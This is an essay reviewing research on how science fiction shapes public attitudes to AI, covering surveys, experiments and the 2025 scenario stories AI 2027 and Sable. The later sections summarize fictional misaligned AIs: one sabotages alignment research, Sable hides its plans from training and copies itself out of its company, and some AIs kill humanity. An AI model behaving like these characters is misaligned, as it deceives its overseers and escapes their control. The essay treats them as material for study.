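Thinking of a film was not linked to opposing AI. Brewer and colleagues measured support by asking about developing AI, funding research on it and banning it, and combined the answers into a scale from 0 to 4. People who had named a fictional AI scored about the same as everyone else after adjustment for age, education, politics and other differences. People who had described a danger, such as a takeover, surveillance or lost jobs, scored about a quarter of a point lower. Only 1 per cent of the sample mentioned both a danger and a fictional AI. For some people, Skynet seems to be a familiar example rather than the reason for their opinion.

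Some respondents do plainly treat fiction as evidence about AI. One American in the survey by Kelley and colleagues asked whether nobody watched films or read science fiction, and added, "It ALWAYS ends badly". The counts suggest that such comments are unusual, though they are easy to quote.

### People who find screen AI realistic

Nader and colleagues looked for a link between what people think of AI on screen and what they expect from real AI. They compared people who agreed that entertainment media depict AI realistically with people who disagreed.

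| Belief about real AI | Find screen AI realistic | Find it unrealistic |
|---|---|---|
| It could take over the world | 108 of 455 (24%) | 33 of 175 (19%) |
| It could replace human jobs | 247 of 455 (54%) | 120 of 175 (69%) |
| It could run surveillance on people | 207 of 455 (45%) | 104 of 175 (59%) |
| I could have an emotional relationship with one | 153 of 361 (42%) | 23 of 149 (15%) |
| I am optimistic about its future | 300 of 362 (83%) | 77 of 121 (64%) |

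People who found screen AI realistic were less likely than the sceptics to expect job losses and surveillance, and much more likely to think they could grow fond of a machine. They still named job loss more than twice as often as a takeover. The paper's abstract summarizes these results badly when it says that this group was more likely to see AI as an apocalyptic robot or an emotional partner than to imagine it taking jobs or running surveillance.

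Believers and sceptics differ by only five percentage points on takeover. Researchers usually want a p-value, the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the groups didn't really differ, below 0.05. (The abstract gives the threshold as 0.5, evidently a misprint for the 0.05 in the method section.) The paper reports a p-value of 0.005 for takeover, but a standard chi-square test on the four counts in the table gives about 0.19. The lower figure may come from a test that also included the roughly 590 people who took neither side, about 15 per cent of whom expected a takeover. Either way, the gap between believers and sceptics could easily be chance.

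The firmer results have little to do with fear. People who found AI on screen realistic were more optimistic about real AI, perhaps because they were thinking of helpful robots. When Nader and colleagues asked which images of AI from entertainment come to mind, 647 people chose helpful robots and 527 chose killer robots. The direction of cause is also unclear, since someone who already expects machines to take over has good reason to call *The Terminator* realistic.

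Nader and colleagues also compared people by where they got their information. Those who named entertainment as a source were no more likely than others to think AI could take over the world. They were more likely to think it could replace jobs (1.39 times the odds), but so were people who named the news (1.45 times the odds).

Ratings of individual titles give a similar impression. Majorities said that *Her*, *I, Robot* and *Black Mirror*, a television series about technology going wrong, were realistic. Only 35 per cent called the *Terminator* films realistic, and 49 per cent called them unrealistic. If people take less from stories they find unrealistic, as Horton and colleagues found with short texts, *Black Mirror* may influence its viewers more than the *Terminator* films influence theirs. People have also used *Black Mirror* as a comparison in public debate. When New York's police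 acquired a robot dog, council members who objected mentioned the machines that hunt people in the episode "Metalhead". The police ended the contract in April 2021, but Nader and colleagues don't show that the episode changed anyone's mind.

### Viewing and support for AI

Brewer and colleagues asked 1,936 people in March 2020 how often they watched science fiction, then interviewed 1,205 of them again in September and October. This let them test whether viewing in March predicted a change in support for AI by the autumn.

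Support for AI changed by about the same amount among frequent viewers and non-viewers, and viewing had no clear link with support in March either. Frequent viewers were more likely to name a fictional AI when asked what came to mind, but no more likely to describe AI as a danger. By contrast, people who followed technology news nearly every day moved about a third of a point further in AI's favour than people who rarely did.

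*New survey finds science fiction one of many factors impacting views* (2020), a University of Delaware press release apparently about the first round of this survey, claims more in its headline than the later paper found. In the paper, watching science fiction mattered only in combination with other habits. Among people who regularly followed technology news, the model predicted a score of 2.89 for regular science fiction viewers and 2.30 for non-viewers. Among people who didn't follow such news, viewing made almost no difference.

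Conversation showed the opposite pattern. Science fiction fans who often talked about technology had a predicted score of 1.77, compared with 2.65 for fans who never did. Brewer and colleagues suggest that news coverage, which was mostly favourable, made the friendlier fictional machines seem more believable, while the frightening ones made better conversation. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers had predicted only the pattern for news. They explained the result for conversation afterwards, and they did not record what the fans talked about. The three combinations they tested also added less than one percentage point to the share of differences in support that the model could explain, and Brewer and colleagues rightly warn against making much of them.

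A February 2024 survey asked 1,015 American adults about two technologies that don't exist, mind uploading, as in *Transcendence*, and terraforming, or making another planet fit to live on. Frequent science fiction viewers were more in favour of both. Feeling absorbed in science fiction was linked to support for terraforming but not for uploading. Support was more strongly linked to following science news than to watching science fiction.

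Several *Black Mirror* episodes show uploaded minds in prison or in pain, yet the people who watch the most science fiction were still the keenest on mind uploading. This suggests that viewers don't simply absorb a story's warning. One explanation is that even a frightening story makes a technology seem exciting. Another is that people who already like new technology watch more science fiction. A survey taken once can't distinguish between these explanations.

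### Worried people and worrying films

The same problem affects any survey that finds a link between films and fear. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, half are anxious by temperament, half are calm, and films have no effect on anyone's beliefs. The anxious people are drawn to stories about what worries them, so 400 of them watch films about killer machines, compared with 100 of the calm people. Whether or not they watch, 60 per cent of the anxious people and 10 per cent of the calm people fear an AI takeover.

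A pollster compares viewers with non-viewers without measuring temperament. Of the 500 viewers, 240 anxious people and 10 calm people are afraid, for a total of 250, or half. Of the 500 non-viewers, 60 anxious people and 40 calm people are afraid, for a total of 100, or a fifth. Viewers are two and a half times as likely to fear a takeover, and a newspaper could report that killer-robot films frighten the public, although the films made nobody in this town more afraid. If the pollster had compared people of the same temperament, the link would have disappeared, because anxious viewers and anxious non-viewers are equally afraid.

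The error can also go in the opposite direction. If calm people liked these films and anxious people avoided them, in the same proportions, only a fifth of viewers would be afraid, compared with half of non-viewers. The films would then appear to calm people. Real audiences probably include people of both kinds, so a survey that finds no link, like the one by Brewer and colleagues, doesn't prove that films have no effect, because frightened people staying away could hide a real one.

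Temperament seems to matter for opinions about AI. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey of 402 Americans that the psychologists Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano carried out in June 2023. More neurotic and lonelier people had less favourable views of AI's large-scale impact. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that linked fear of AI to neuroticism in both China and Germany. Brewer and colleagues controlled for more than a dozen other differences between people, including politics, religion and reliance on technology, but not for personality.

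Interviewing people twice reduces the problem. In the invented town nobody's fear changes, so a pollster who came back six months later would find viewers and non-viewers each as afraid as before, and would rightly doubt that the films were responsible. But the method can still mislead if something else between the interviews affects viewers and non-viewers differently. It also can't detect an effect that was complete before the first interview, and most adults in the 2020 survey had already had decades to see *The Terminator*.

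Cultivation raises a related difficulty, because it concerns depictions of the world that nearly everyone has encountered. If four in five people have seen one of these films, and many of the rest know Skynet from jokes and headlines, there are few unexposed people to compare them with. Films could then have changed almost everyone's idea of AI by a similar amount, and a survey comparing heavy and light viewers would not detect the change.

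Some researchers have asked people whether fiction influenced them. For *A Survey of Beliefs and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Santos, Silva and colleagues (2023) surveyed 121 volunteers in January and February 2023. All but eight said that science fiction had influenced their view of AI at least slightly, and 16 said it had done so extremely. But the researchers had advertised the survey on online forums for fans of science fiction and AI, and then among their own contacts. At least 41 of the volunteers had doctorates. People who choose to answer a survey about science fiction are likely to think it matters, and even people in a representative sample might not know where their beliefs came from.

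### Differences between countries

Kelley and colleagues found much larger differences between countries than anyone has found between viewers and non-viewers. They asked people what feelings the phrase "artificial intelligence" brought to mind. In Australia, Canada, the United States and France, 30 to 33 per cent gave a worried answer, compared with 21 per cent in Brazil, 14 per cent in South Korea, 11 per cent in Nigeria and 9 per cent in India. About half of Indian respondents and about a fifth of Americans expected AI to be mostly good for society.

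Hollywood films are popular in all of these countries, so seeing them can't be the whole explanation. South Koreans were the most likely to give answers about the future, a category that included robots and Skynet as well as remarks that AI was advanced. Few of them sounded worried, and Kelley and colleagues point out that South Koreans already had a lot of everyday contact with robots and smart homes. People in different countries may also see different local films or interpret the same films differently, but the survey didn't test either possibility.

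Some of the gap may come from the samples. The online panels in Brazil, India and Nigeria had a larger share of city dwellers than those countries do, and respondents on Indian panels are known for giving answers they think will please. Brauner and colleagues also mention a recent cross-cultural study which found that individual differences explained views of AI better than culture did.

Britain resembles the worried countries. For *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal asked a representative British sample about four hopes for AI and four paired fears, which Cave and Dihal had found in fiction. Only two of the eight ideas, that AI would make life easier and that it would make it longer, excited people more than they worried them. Even the other two hopes, that AI would satisfy people's desires and that it would give them power over others, caused more concern than excitement. The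 survey shows how people react to the ideas in these stories, but not whether the stories caused the reaction, since an idea can alarm people the first time they hear it.

### Fears after ChatGPT

Nearly all the surveys that link fiction to opinions about AI date from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Since then, many people have been able to form a view from using AI themselves. In March 2025, CBS News (2025) found that 67 per cent of 2,351 American adults felt they had a good understanding of what AI is. The next month, Quinnipiac University (2025) found that 12 per cent felt they knew a great deal about AI and another 35 per cent a good amount. People often overrate their knowledge, but someone who has used a chatbot has more experience of real AI to compare with Skynet than most viewers had in 2020.

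Fear of an AI takeover was still a minority view in 2023. Most of the people Guingrich and Graziano surveyed disagreed with the statement "I worry that AI will take over the world". Brauner and colleagues report that another survey that year found Americans more worried about concrete problems such as lost jobs than about extinction. In 2020, Nader and colleagues had also found that more people mentioned jobs than a takeover: 624 said that AI could replace human jobs, and 228 said that it could take over the world.

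Brauner and colleagues compared 1,110 members of the public with 119 academic AI experts. Each person rated some of 71 statements about the future, which ranged from AI creating many jobs to AI considering humans a threat, as Skynet does. The experts generally thought these developments more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. Experts have presumably seen *The Terminator* too, so the film doesn't make everyone who watches it afraid of AI, although people who work on AI also have professional reasons to think well of it.

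General unease about AI has grown quickly. The Pew Research Center found that 37 per cent of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021, 52 per cent in 2023 and 50 per cent in 2025. The arrival of ChatGPT, and the news coverage and expert warnings that followed, are much likelier causes of the 15-point rise between 2021 and 2023 than films people had known for decades. Old films could still have affected what people imagined once the news had made them uneasy, but Pew's question didn't measure that.

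## What experiments have found, 2015 to 2026

In an experiment, chance decides who sees a film, so researchers can tell whether films frighten people or frightened people choose the films. That is hard to tell from a survey. If a researcher tossed a coin for each person in the invented town of anxious and calm adults, the film group and the other group would have about the same number of anxious people. About 35 per cent of each group would then fear a takeover, and the researcher would rightly conclude that the film had made no difference.

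Few researchers have run experiments with fiction about AI. The earliest used stories about helpful robots, and most later ones used articles or headlines.

### Two helpful robots

People often find an almost human machine more unsettling than an obviously mechanical one, an effect called the uncanny valley. Mara and Appel (2015), in *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots*, tested whether a story could weaken it. At a technology museum in Austria, 75 people met Telenoid, a puppet-sized robot that relays a human operator's voice, expressions and gestures. Beforehand, some read a short science fiction story about the robot, some read a factual leaflet and the rest read nothing. The story's opening introduces Telenoid as a communication robot from an interstellar age that helps people on Earth keep up their relationships (EEJournal, *Giving a robot an origin story makes you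 more likely to trust*).

The story readers found the robot less eerie than either of the other groups did. OnFiction's *Research Bulletin* (2015) adds that the operator didn't know what anyone had read, so couldn't have been friendlier to the story readers. But the story gave Telenoid a kind purpose, and a story in which it lured people to their deaths might have had the opposite effect. Each group also had only about 25 people, and studies that small often overstate the size of the differences they find.

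Appel, Mara and two colleagues then tested the effect of a whole film. They randomly assigned students to watch *Robot and Frank* (2012), in which an ageing jewel thief with a failing memory befriends the robot that looks after him, or *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), about journalists who interview a man building a time machine. The films were about the same length, and the two audiences became equally absorbed. After excluding anyone who already knew either film or missed the follow-up, the researchers had 56 students, 29 of whom had watched *Robot and Frank*.

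Those 29 people rated their understanding of how humanoid robots could help elderly people a full point higher on a five-point scale. The difference was almost as large about two weeks later. The result is less impressive because one of the statements they rated was that they could name several chores such a robot might do, and they had just watched an 89-minute film in which a robot did them.

The film had no clear effect on students' willingness to use such a robot themselves, but Appel and colleagues found an indirect link. Each extra point of clarity went with 0.38 points more on a scale of how well care robots fitted the student's own principles, and each point on that scale went with 0.79 points more willingness to use one. Multiplying these figures by the film's 1.00-point effect on clarity gives an indirect gain of 0.30 points in willingness. Only the film was assigned at random,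 though, so students who already liked the idea of care robots may have given higher answers to all the later questions, whichever film they saw.

The overall difference in willingness was 0.16 of a point, so something else about the film must have offset part of the indirect gain. Appel and colleagues suggest that understanding a new technology better can also put people off it. They also accept that a film that portrays technology as the dangerous result of human arrogance might produce more negative results.

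### What 56 students can reveal

A small experiment can miss a real effect. Researchers usually want at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting one, using the customary p-value threshold of 0.05. For two groups with n₁ and n₂ people, the smallest effect that meets this standard is roughly

2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

The answer is in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores spread around the average. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. A difference has to be 1.96 times its margin of chance variation to pass the threshold, and the extra 0.84 ensures that four in five studies would pass.

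With groups of 29 and 27, the smallest effect the study could reliably detect was about 0.75 standard deviations (2.8 × √(1/29 + 1/27)), or about 0.7 of a point out of five on the scale of willingness to use a robot. The film's effect on clarity was well above this limit, but most effects of a single story on attitudes are much smaller. The result for willingness is compatible with anything from a fall of a third of a point to a rise of two-thirds. If the true effect is the observed 0.16, detecting it reliably would have taken more than 500 people in each group.

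Appel and colleagues acknowledged that their sample was small and said it was hard to recruit people for a two-hour session and a second survey. The students watched in groups of 5 to 18, so if the mood in a room affected everyone there, the experiment provided even less independent information than 56 separate viewings would have.

### Labels and reminders

Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young published a much larger experiment on killer robots in 2018 and summarized it for Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science fiction films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half answered these questions before giving their opinion of autonomous weapons, so the films were fresh in their minds, and half answered afterwards. The researchers also varied whether the survey called the weapons "killer robots".

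Neither change had a significant effect on opinion overall. People who had seen many science fiction films were more opposed to the weapons, and their opposition was stronger if the film questions came first. This applied only to the most devoted viewers.

The experiment randomized the order of the questions but not how many films people had seen. The greater opposition among fans is therefore a correlation, with the same weakness as those in the surveys. The effect of the reminder is better evidence, although it comes from a small part of the sample. The effect of thinking about films people already know may also differ from the effect of seeing them for the first time.

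By the same formula, an experiment with two groups of 500 can reliably detect effects as small as about 0.18 standard deviations, or about nine percentage points on a yes-or-no question that divides the public evenly. The experiment therefore makes it unlikely that reminders of Hollywood or the campaigners' slogan explain most of the opposition to these weapons, but either could have changed the minds of a few people in a hundred.

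Carpenter had already described a test of the wording in a post for Duck of Minerva. The test seems to draw on the same survey, so it shouldn't count as a second confirmation. Opponents of the campaign had accused it of using the phrase "killer robots" to frighten the public, and Carpenter also considered whether the phrase made a serious subject sound silly. She found almost no difference in either direction, and nearly 40 per cent of Americans were strongly opposed to the weapons. The phrase could still have frightened some people and amused others, with the two effects cancelling out in the average.

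Arguments seem to affect public opinion of autonomous weapons more than labels do. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz reports that public support for the weapons rose when his survey presented them as more necessary. People who accept that claim have a reason to change their minds, but the label "killer robot" gives them no new information because they already know the weapons are robots that kill.

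A recent experiment on language supports this interpretation. Critics of science fiction often complain that it teaches people to talk about software as if it were a person. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 718 Americans several pages about language models or about the systems that recommend products and films. Half read a version that used human terms, saying for example that nobody understands how the models "think", while the rest read a version that described the mechanisms behind the models. The wording made no substantial difference to readers' views on responsibility for harm, loss of control, jobs, safety testing or AI's effect on society. Hou and colleagues note that such language could still have an effect over years of exposure, as cultivation theory would predict.

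### Dystopias and political violence

Some of the best evidence that films can change political opinions comes from stories that have little to do with AI. In *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018), Calvert Jones and Celia Paris reported three experiments on dystopian fiction, in which a cruel elite rules and the heroes rebel. They recruited 272 adults online and more than 700 people of college age. They also described the work for Good Authority.

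In the first experiment, some people read an extract from *The Hunger Games* or *Divergent*, two popular series of dystopian novels for teenagers, and then watched scenes from the film version. Compared with people who read and watched nothing, they were more likely to say that armed rebellion could be justified and that justice sometimes requires violence. The increase was about eight percentage points for each series. The violence on screen might have caused this, so in the second experiment Jones and Paris showed another group violent scenes from the *Fast and the Furious* car-chase films. Those scenes had no significant effect, while the dystopian film again did.

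In their third experiment, Jones and Paris used real news reports and footage of protests in Thailand in 2013 and 2014, in which security forces used tear gas and water cannon on crowds. The news had little effect, but the fiction again raised acceptance of violence by seven to eight points. Jones and Paris conclude that fictional stories can be more powerful than news. Their comparison is too loose to prove this in general, because the Thai reports were about a foreign dispute that few of the viewers can have followed, whereas *The Hunger Games* has a sympathetic heroine and a simple conflict. When Green and Brock used the same text and changed only whether it was labelled fact or fiction, it was equally persuasive.

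Immediately after people encountered the stories, the experiments measured what they said could be justified. Jones and Paris think it highly unlikely that such stories alone would lead anyone to riot. They found no sign that the stories reduced trust in politics or people's belief that they could influence it, although many critics of dystopian fiction had expected these effects.

The finding most relevant to AI may be that the stories changed opinions about what ordinary people are justified in doing to a cruel government, which is what the heroes spend most of their time deciding. *Terminator 2* contains a similar lesson, since Sarah Connor tries to kill an engineer and then helps blow up his company's laboratory to prevent Skynet. An experiment that asked viewers only how likely a machine takeover is would not detect any change in what they think people are justified in doing to stop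 one.

### The distraction objection

Many critics argue that stories about extinction draw attention away from harm that AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how to assess extreme risks, quotes a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI poses risks today. One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* made the point more carefully, saying that thought experiments about superintelligence are vivid and so easy to discuss, but that the greatest risk may lie elsewhere. The Royal Society report had raised the same worry. All these arguments depend on people having a limited amount of concern, so that a story that makes them worry more about one risk makes them worry less about others.

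Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of existential risk draws attention away from AI's present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, of whom 1,500 were from Britain and the rest from the United States. One group read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. In the first experiment, participants then rated what AI could cause. In the second, they rated how likely and how serious its effects would be, and in the third they rated all of these.

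The extinction headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 of a point on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the objection were right, ratings of present harms should also have fallen. The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines on those ratings, compared with reading nothing. The p-values are adjusted for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested.

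| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI could cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI could cause them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| They are likely within ten years | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| They are likely within ten years | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| They would have a large impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
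| They would have a large impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one is clearly more than chance. The one decrease, in the second study, is almost strong enough to count as evidence of distraction, but it didn't recur in the larger third study. People in every group of the third study also thought AI was more able and more likely to cause present harms than catastrophes.

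This is good evidence that one fear doesn't simply replace the other in a reader's mind. But the test used news-style texts, which ChatGPT had rewritten from real headlines to resemble the *New York Times*, and a two-hour film with characters and a plot might affect people differently. Participants could also rate extinction higher without rating bias lower, whereas newspapers have limited space and legislators have limited time. Stories about extinction could still crowd out other subjects there even if readers worry about both, and Hoes and Gilardi's experiments weren't designed to detect that.

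### Warnings that changed minds

A brief search found no experiment that randomly assigned people to a story about a hostile superintelligence and then measured their belief in existential risk. The closest studies used short accounts of other harms, or non-fiction about catastrophe.

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment that Tabi Ward led for an honours thesis. Her team wrote short stories about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the use of AI to design chemical weapons. Each story had one version about a single victim and another that used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read one story and reported their concern about AI before and after.

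Concern rose after every story, and it rose more when the story had an individual victim. The overall rise is the weaker finding, because everyone read about some harm from AI and may have guessed what answer the researchers expected. The comparison between versions doesn't have this problem. The most persuasive story, about one victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, was the only one set in a hypothetical future. A story about an invented future can evidently be as persuasive as real news, though this one may have raised more concern because a nerve agent is deadlier than a deepfake.

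Existential risk is hard to present this way because it has no victims yet. Film-makers get around this by inventing a victim. *The Terminator* is about the end of civilization, but most of the film is about whether one waitress will survive. One forum reader doubted that the advice applied to existential risk, saying that very specific accounts of a takeover seem to backfire.

Hou and colleagues had a separate group of 97 people read extracts from three published articles about catastrophic and large-scale harm from AI, to check that a single session could change opinions. It changed them substantially. The questions included whether people might lose the ability to switch off very advanced systems. However, the articles made explicit arguments, and the analysis excluded readers who failed a comprehension quiz, whereas nobody tests whether cinema audiences followed the reasoning about Skynet.

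Another experiment used a recent real event that could have come from a novel. Shortly after the launch of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers gave 170 Americans an article about either such networks or AI that serves human needs. *Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media (AOSM) Concept Increases Perception* reports that the first article made people, mainly heavy users of AI, see AI as more of an existential threat. With about 85 people per group, the difference between heavy and light users is very uncertain, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if experience with real AI made people harder to frighten.

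### Feeling close to a danger

A story might make a danger feel real without changing what people want governments to do about it. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured both in *The As-If Machine*. Their system asks about a person's life, invents an event that affects it and helps the person write the story by suggesting short continuations, which they can accept or ignore. The stories weren't about dangerous AI. In one experiment, with 1,007 Americans, those who used the system for its main purpose wrote about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because of cuts to science funding. In the other, with 894 people, the stories were about a cyberattack on satellites.

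Each experiment had two comparison groups. One read a story by experts on the same general subject, and the other used the writing system for an unrelated fantasy, such as meeting a celebrity. The second group separates the effect of the subject from the effect of spending several minutes writing with an AI.

Writing a personal story made the problem feel closer than reading the experts' story did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. The effects on policy opinions differed much more, at 0.16 and 0.54 respectively. For science funding, the difference from the group that wrote about something unrelated was only 0.10, which could be chance. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellites because the subject is less politically divisive. But they also used different questions in the two experiments, so the subject may not explain the whole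 gap.

In both experiments, the effects tended to be larger among people who knew less about the subject. This fits Nader and colleagues' suggestion that fiction has more influence when people have few other sources. A further analysis linked the change in opinions mainly to how relevant the problem felt, and much less to narrative transportation. The researchers didn't vary either of these separately, so this doesn't refute Green and Brock. But it raises the possibility that a viewer could be completely absorbed in *The Terminator* and change no opinion, because nothing in it seems relevant to their own life.

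### The missing experiment

Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, offer one explanation for the lack of such work. They recommend experiments in which people experience simulated future technologies, but think many scientists avoid them because it is hard to know whether the results are valid. The effects of a story about superintelligence are easier to test than those of a simulated superintelligence, because the story already exists and researchers would be measuring how it affects people now.

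The main difficulty is choosing what to compare a frightening AI film with. If its viewers become more worried than people who watched a comedy, the cause might be fear in general. One solution is to commission a short film in two versions. In the first, a superintelligent machine takes control of a country by deceiving officials and copying itself abroad. In the second, a human conspirator does the same by steps as similar as possible, with the same cast and ending. Any difference in viewers' beliefs about AI would then come from the villain being a machine.

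A third group could read an article that makes the argument without a plot, and a fourth could read about AI with no mention of catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a similar control in a study of AI experts, some of whom read a *WIRED* article that avoids existential risk. Researchers would also have to repeat the experiment with a second story, as Jones and Paris did with *Divergent*, to check that the result wasn't peculiar to the first. Another version could change the machine's motive, for example to hatred or a badly chosen goal, to test the complaint that stories about hateful machines teach people the wrong lesson.

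The questions should measure attention, belief and policy support separately. Participants could list the problems that most concern them, estimate the chance that AI will cause extinction or a permanent loss of human control this century, and say which laws they support. They could also divide a fixed budget between present and future dangers. This would test the distraction objection more strictly than separate ratings would, because more money for one danger would mean less for the other. Another question could check whether participants had picked up the misconception that a machine must be conscious to be dangerous.

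A study would need about 390 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, slightly larger than the smaller effect on opinions that Ashkinaze and colleagues found. If a fifth dropped out before a follow-up a month later, a study with four groups would need nearly 2,000 people at the start. The follow-up should look like an unrelated survey, so that people don't repeat the answers they think the researchers want. Surveying an audience before and after a single event, as researchers did at a Harvard book talk in March 2026, is much cheaper, but it provides no comparison group of people who missed the event.

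Even the full experiment would measure only how one new story affects people who already know about Skynet, so a small effect wouldn't show that the older films had little influence.

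## Forecasts told as stories, 2025 and 2026

For years Yudkowsky and his allies complained that people got their ideas about AI from fictional disasters, but in 2025 he and others who shared his worries published some themselves. The two best known are *AI 2027*, a free website, and the story of an AI called Sable in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The *AI 2027* team put dates on the events in its story and asked readers to check them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a real disaster to end the way their story does but to differ in almost every other way.

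### A disaster with dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) begins with clumsy AI assistants in mid-2025 and continues almost month by month to superintelligence at the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the project with the forecasters Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen. Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, worked on computing power and security. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts, and his colleagues jokingly credit him with "the fun parts of the story".

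The *AI 2027* team wrote the story one period at a time until it reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. It says it also drew on comments from more than 100 people and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act as governments and companies. For 2025 and 2026, the team mostly extended existing trends. It thought later events could easily run up to five times faster or slower than in the story.

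In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its AI research. China steals OpenBrain's best model early in 2027, and the race between the two countries tightens. Researchers at OpenBrain then find signs that a newer model is sabotaging their work on alignment. Someone leaks a memo about this to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

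In one ending, the committee votes to carry on. The model designs a successor to serve its own aims, and governments hand the machines a huge robot economy for fear of falling behind. The American and Chinese AIs then negotiate a false peace and merge, much as Colossus joins its Soviet counterpart. In 2030, when the machines no longer need people, they kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the other ending, OpenBrain slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design. It gets an AI that does what its makers want, though they didn't have time to be sure.

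The writers finished the deadly ending first and thought it more likely. In AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says they tried to write a happier ending in which the world paused long enough to solve alignment properly, but couldn't make the politics believable. This is a good example of what an author can learn from plotting a story, although it may also reflect what these writers found easy to imagine.

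The AI in *AI 2027* comes to want, for their own sake, the intermediate aims that instrumental convergence predicts, and it doesn't hate anyone. Lifland, one of the writers, gives that exact outcome a chance of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent, and says the team forced itself to pick one. In the story's most famous event, the AI kills everyone. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would do this below 50 per cent, even if it took over, because keeping people alive would take so few of its resources.

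### A reader in the White House

*AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, a post by the AI Futures Project, the team behind the site, reports that almost a million people visited it in the first few weeks. One reader was almost certainly Vice President JD Vance. In May 2025 he told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, who had recently interviewed Kokotajlo, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." This is firmer evidence than the story about Biden and *Dead Reckoning*, because Vance was speaking for himself, but he said only that he had read the paper. When Douthat asked about pausing AI development, Vance worried that China would not pause too.

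*SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a critical essay posted on LessWrong, cites this interview and complains that people generally read the scenario as a warning about competition with China. The plot makes that reading easy. The committee carries on mainly because it fears China, and the writers present that fear as a cause of the disaster, but a reader who already sees China as the threat may remember only the theft. Officials took a similarly partial lesson from *WarGames*, acting on the danger of hacking but not on the danger of the missiles.

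### Sable

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, came out in September 2025. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded. Most of the book argues directly that nobody knows how to give a superintelligence the goals its makers intend. The middle part tells the story of Sable, a fictional AI.

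A company called Galvanic builds Sable, which does much of its reasoning in a form its makers can't read. While working on hard mathematical problems, Sable forms plans and hides them so that further training won't remove them. It copies itself out of the company, acquires money and gets people to work for it, many of whom don't know who employs them. An engineered disease then makes the world depend on AI for treatments and labour. Sable keeps people alive while it needs them, becomes far more intelligent, and consumes the planet's resources for its own ends.

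Sable's story, like Branwen's, is meant to show how a program without hands could hurt anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the outcome easy to predict and the route hard. They also say a real superintelligence would find methods no human author could think of. Campbell had told Vinge much the same about writing such a character. Sable therefore has to win by methods its less intelligent authors could invent.

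Several reviewers thought Sable was the weakest part of the book. Alexander, who had just helped write a scenario of his own, found the story needlessly dramatic and close to science fiction, partly because a single new technique suddenly makes Sable so capable. Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that the book relies on a sudden leap in ability without properly arguing for one. Her criticism is more serious because it applies to the book's argument as well as its story. If machines improve gradually, people may get to see and correct smaller failures first.

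Max Harms, who wrote *Crystal Society*, also works at MIRI. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* he calls the scenario "really impressive", but doubts that a single American company would lead the field or that China would clearly fall behind. His own novel *Red Heart* (2025) takes place inside a secret Chinese project, where a spy gets to know Yunna, an AI trained above all to accept correction from the people in charge of it. Yunna's makers have tried to prevent what happened to Prime Intellect's maker, whose machine locked him out, but that leaves the question of who should give the orders. Harms has argued for this approach to alignment in his research, and in the novel he explores its dangers without predicting when anything will happen.

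### More convincing and less likely

Supporters of these stories value them because a plot can expose gaps in a plan. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, from the AI Futures Project, gives an example from the team's own work. The team wanted a story in which America and China agree to pause, then realised that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. They added a crash programme to develop it. An essay calling for "an international agreement" could have missed the problem.

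Critics reply that adding detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in 1982 with professional forecasters. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations the next year. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave the higher figure, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone.

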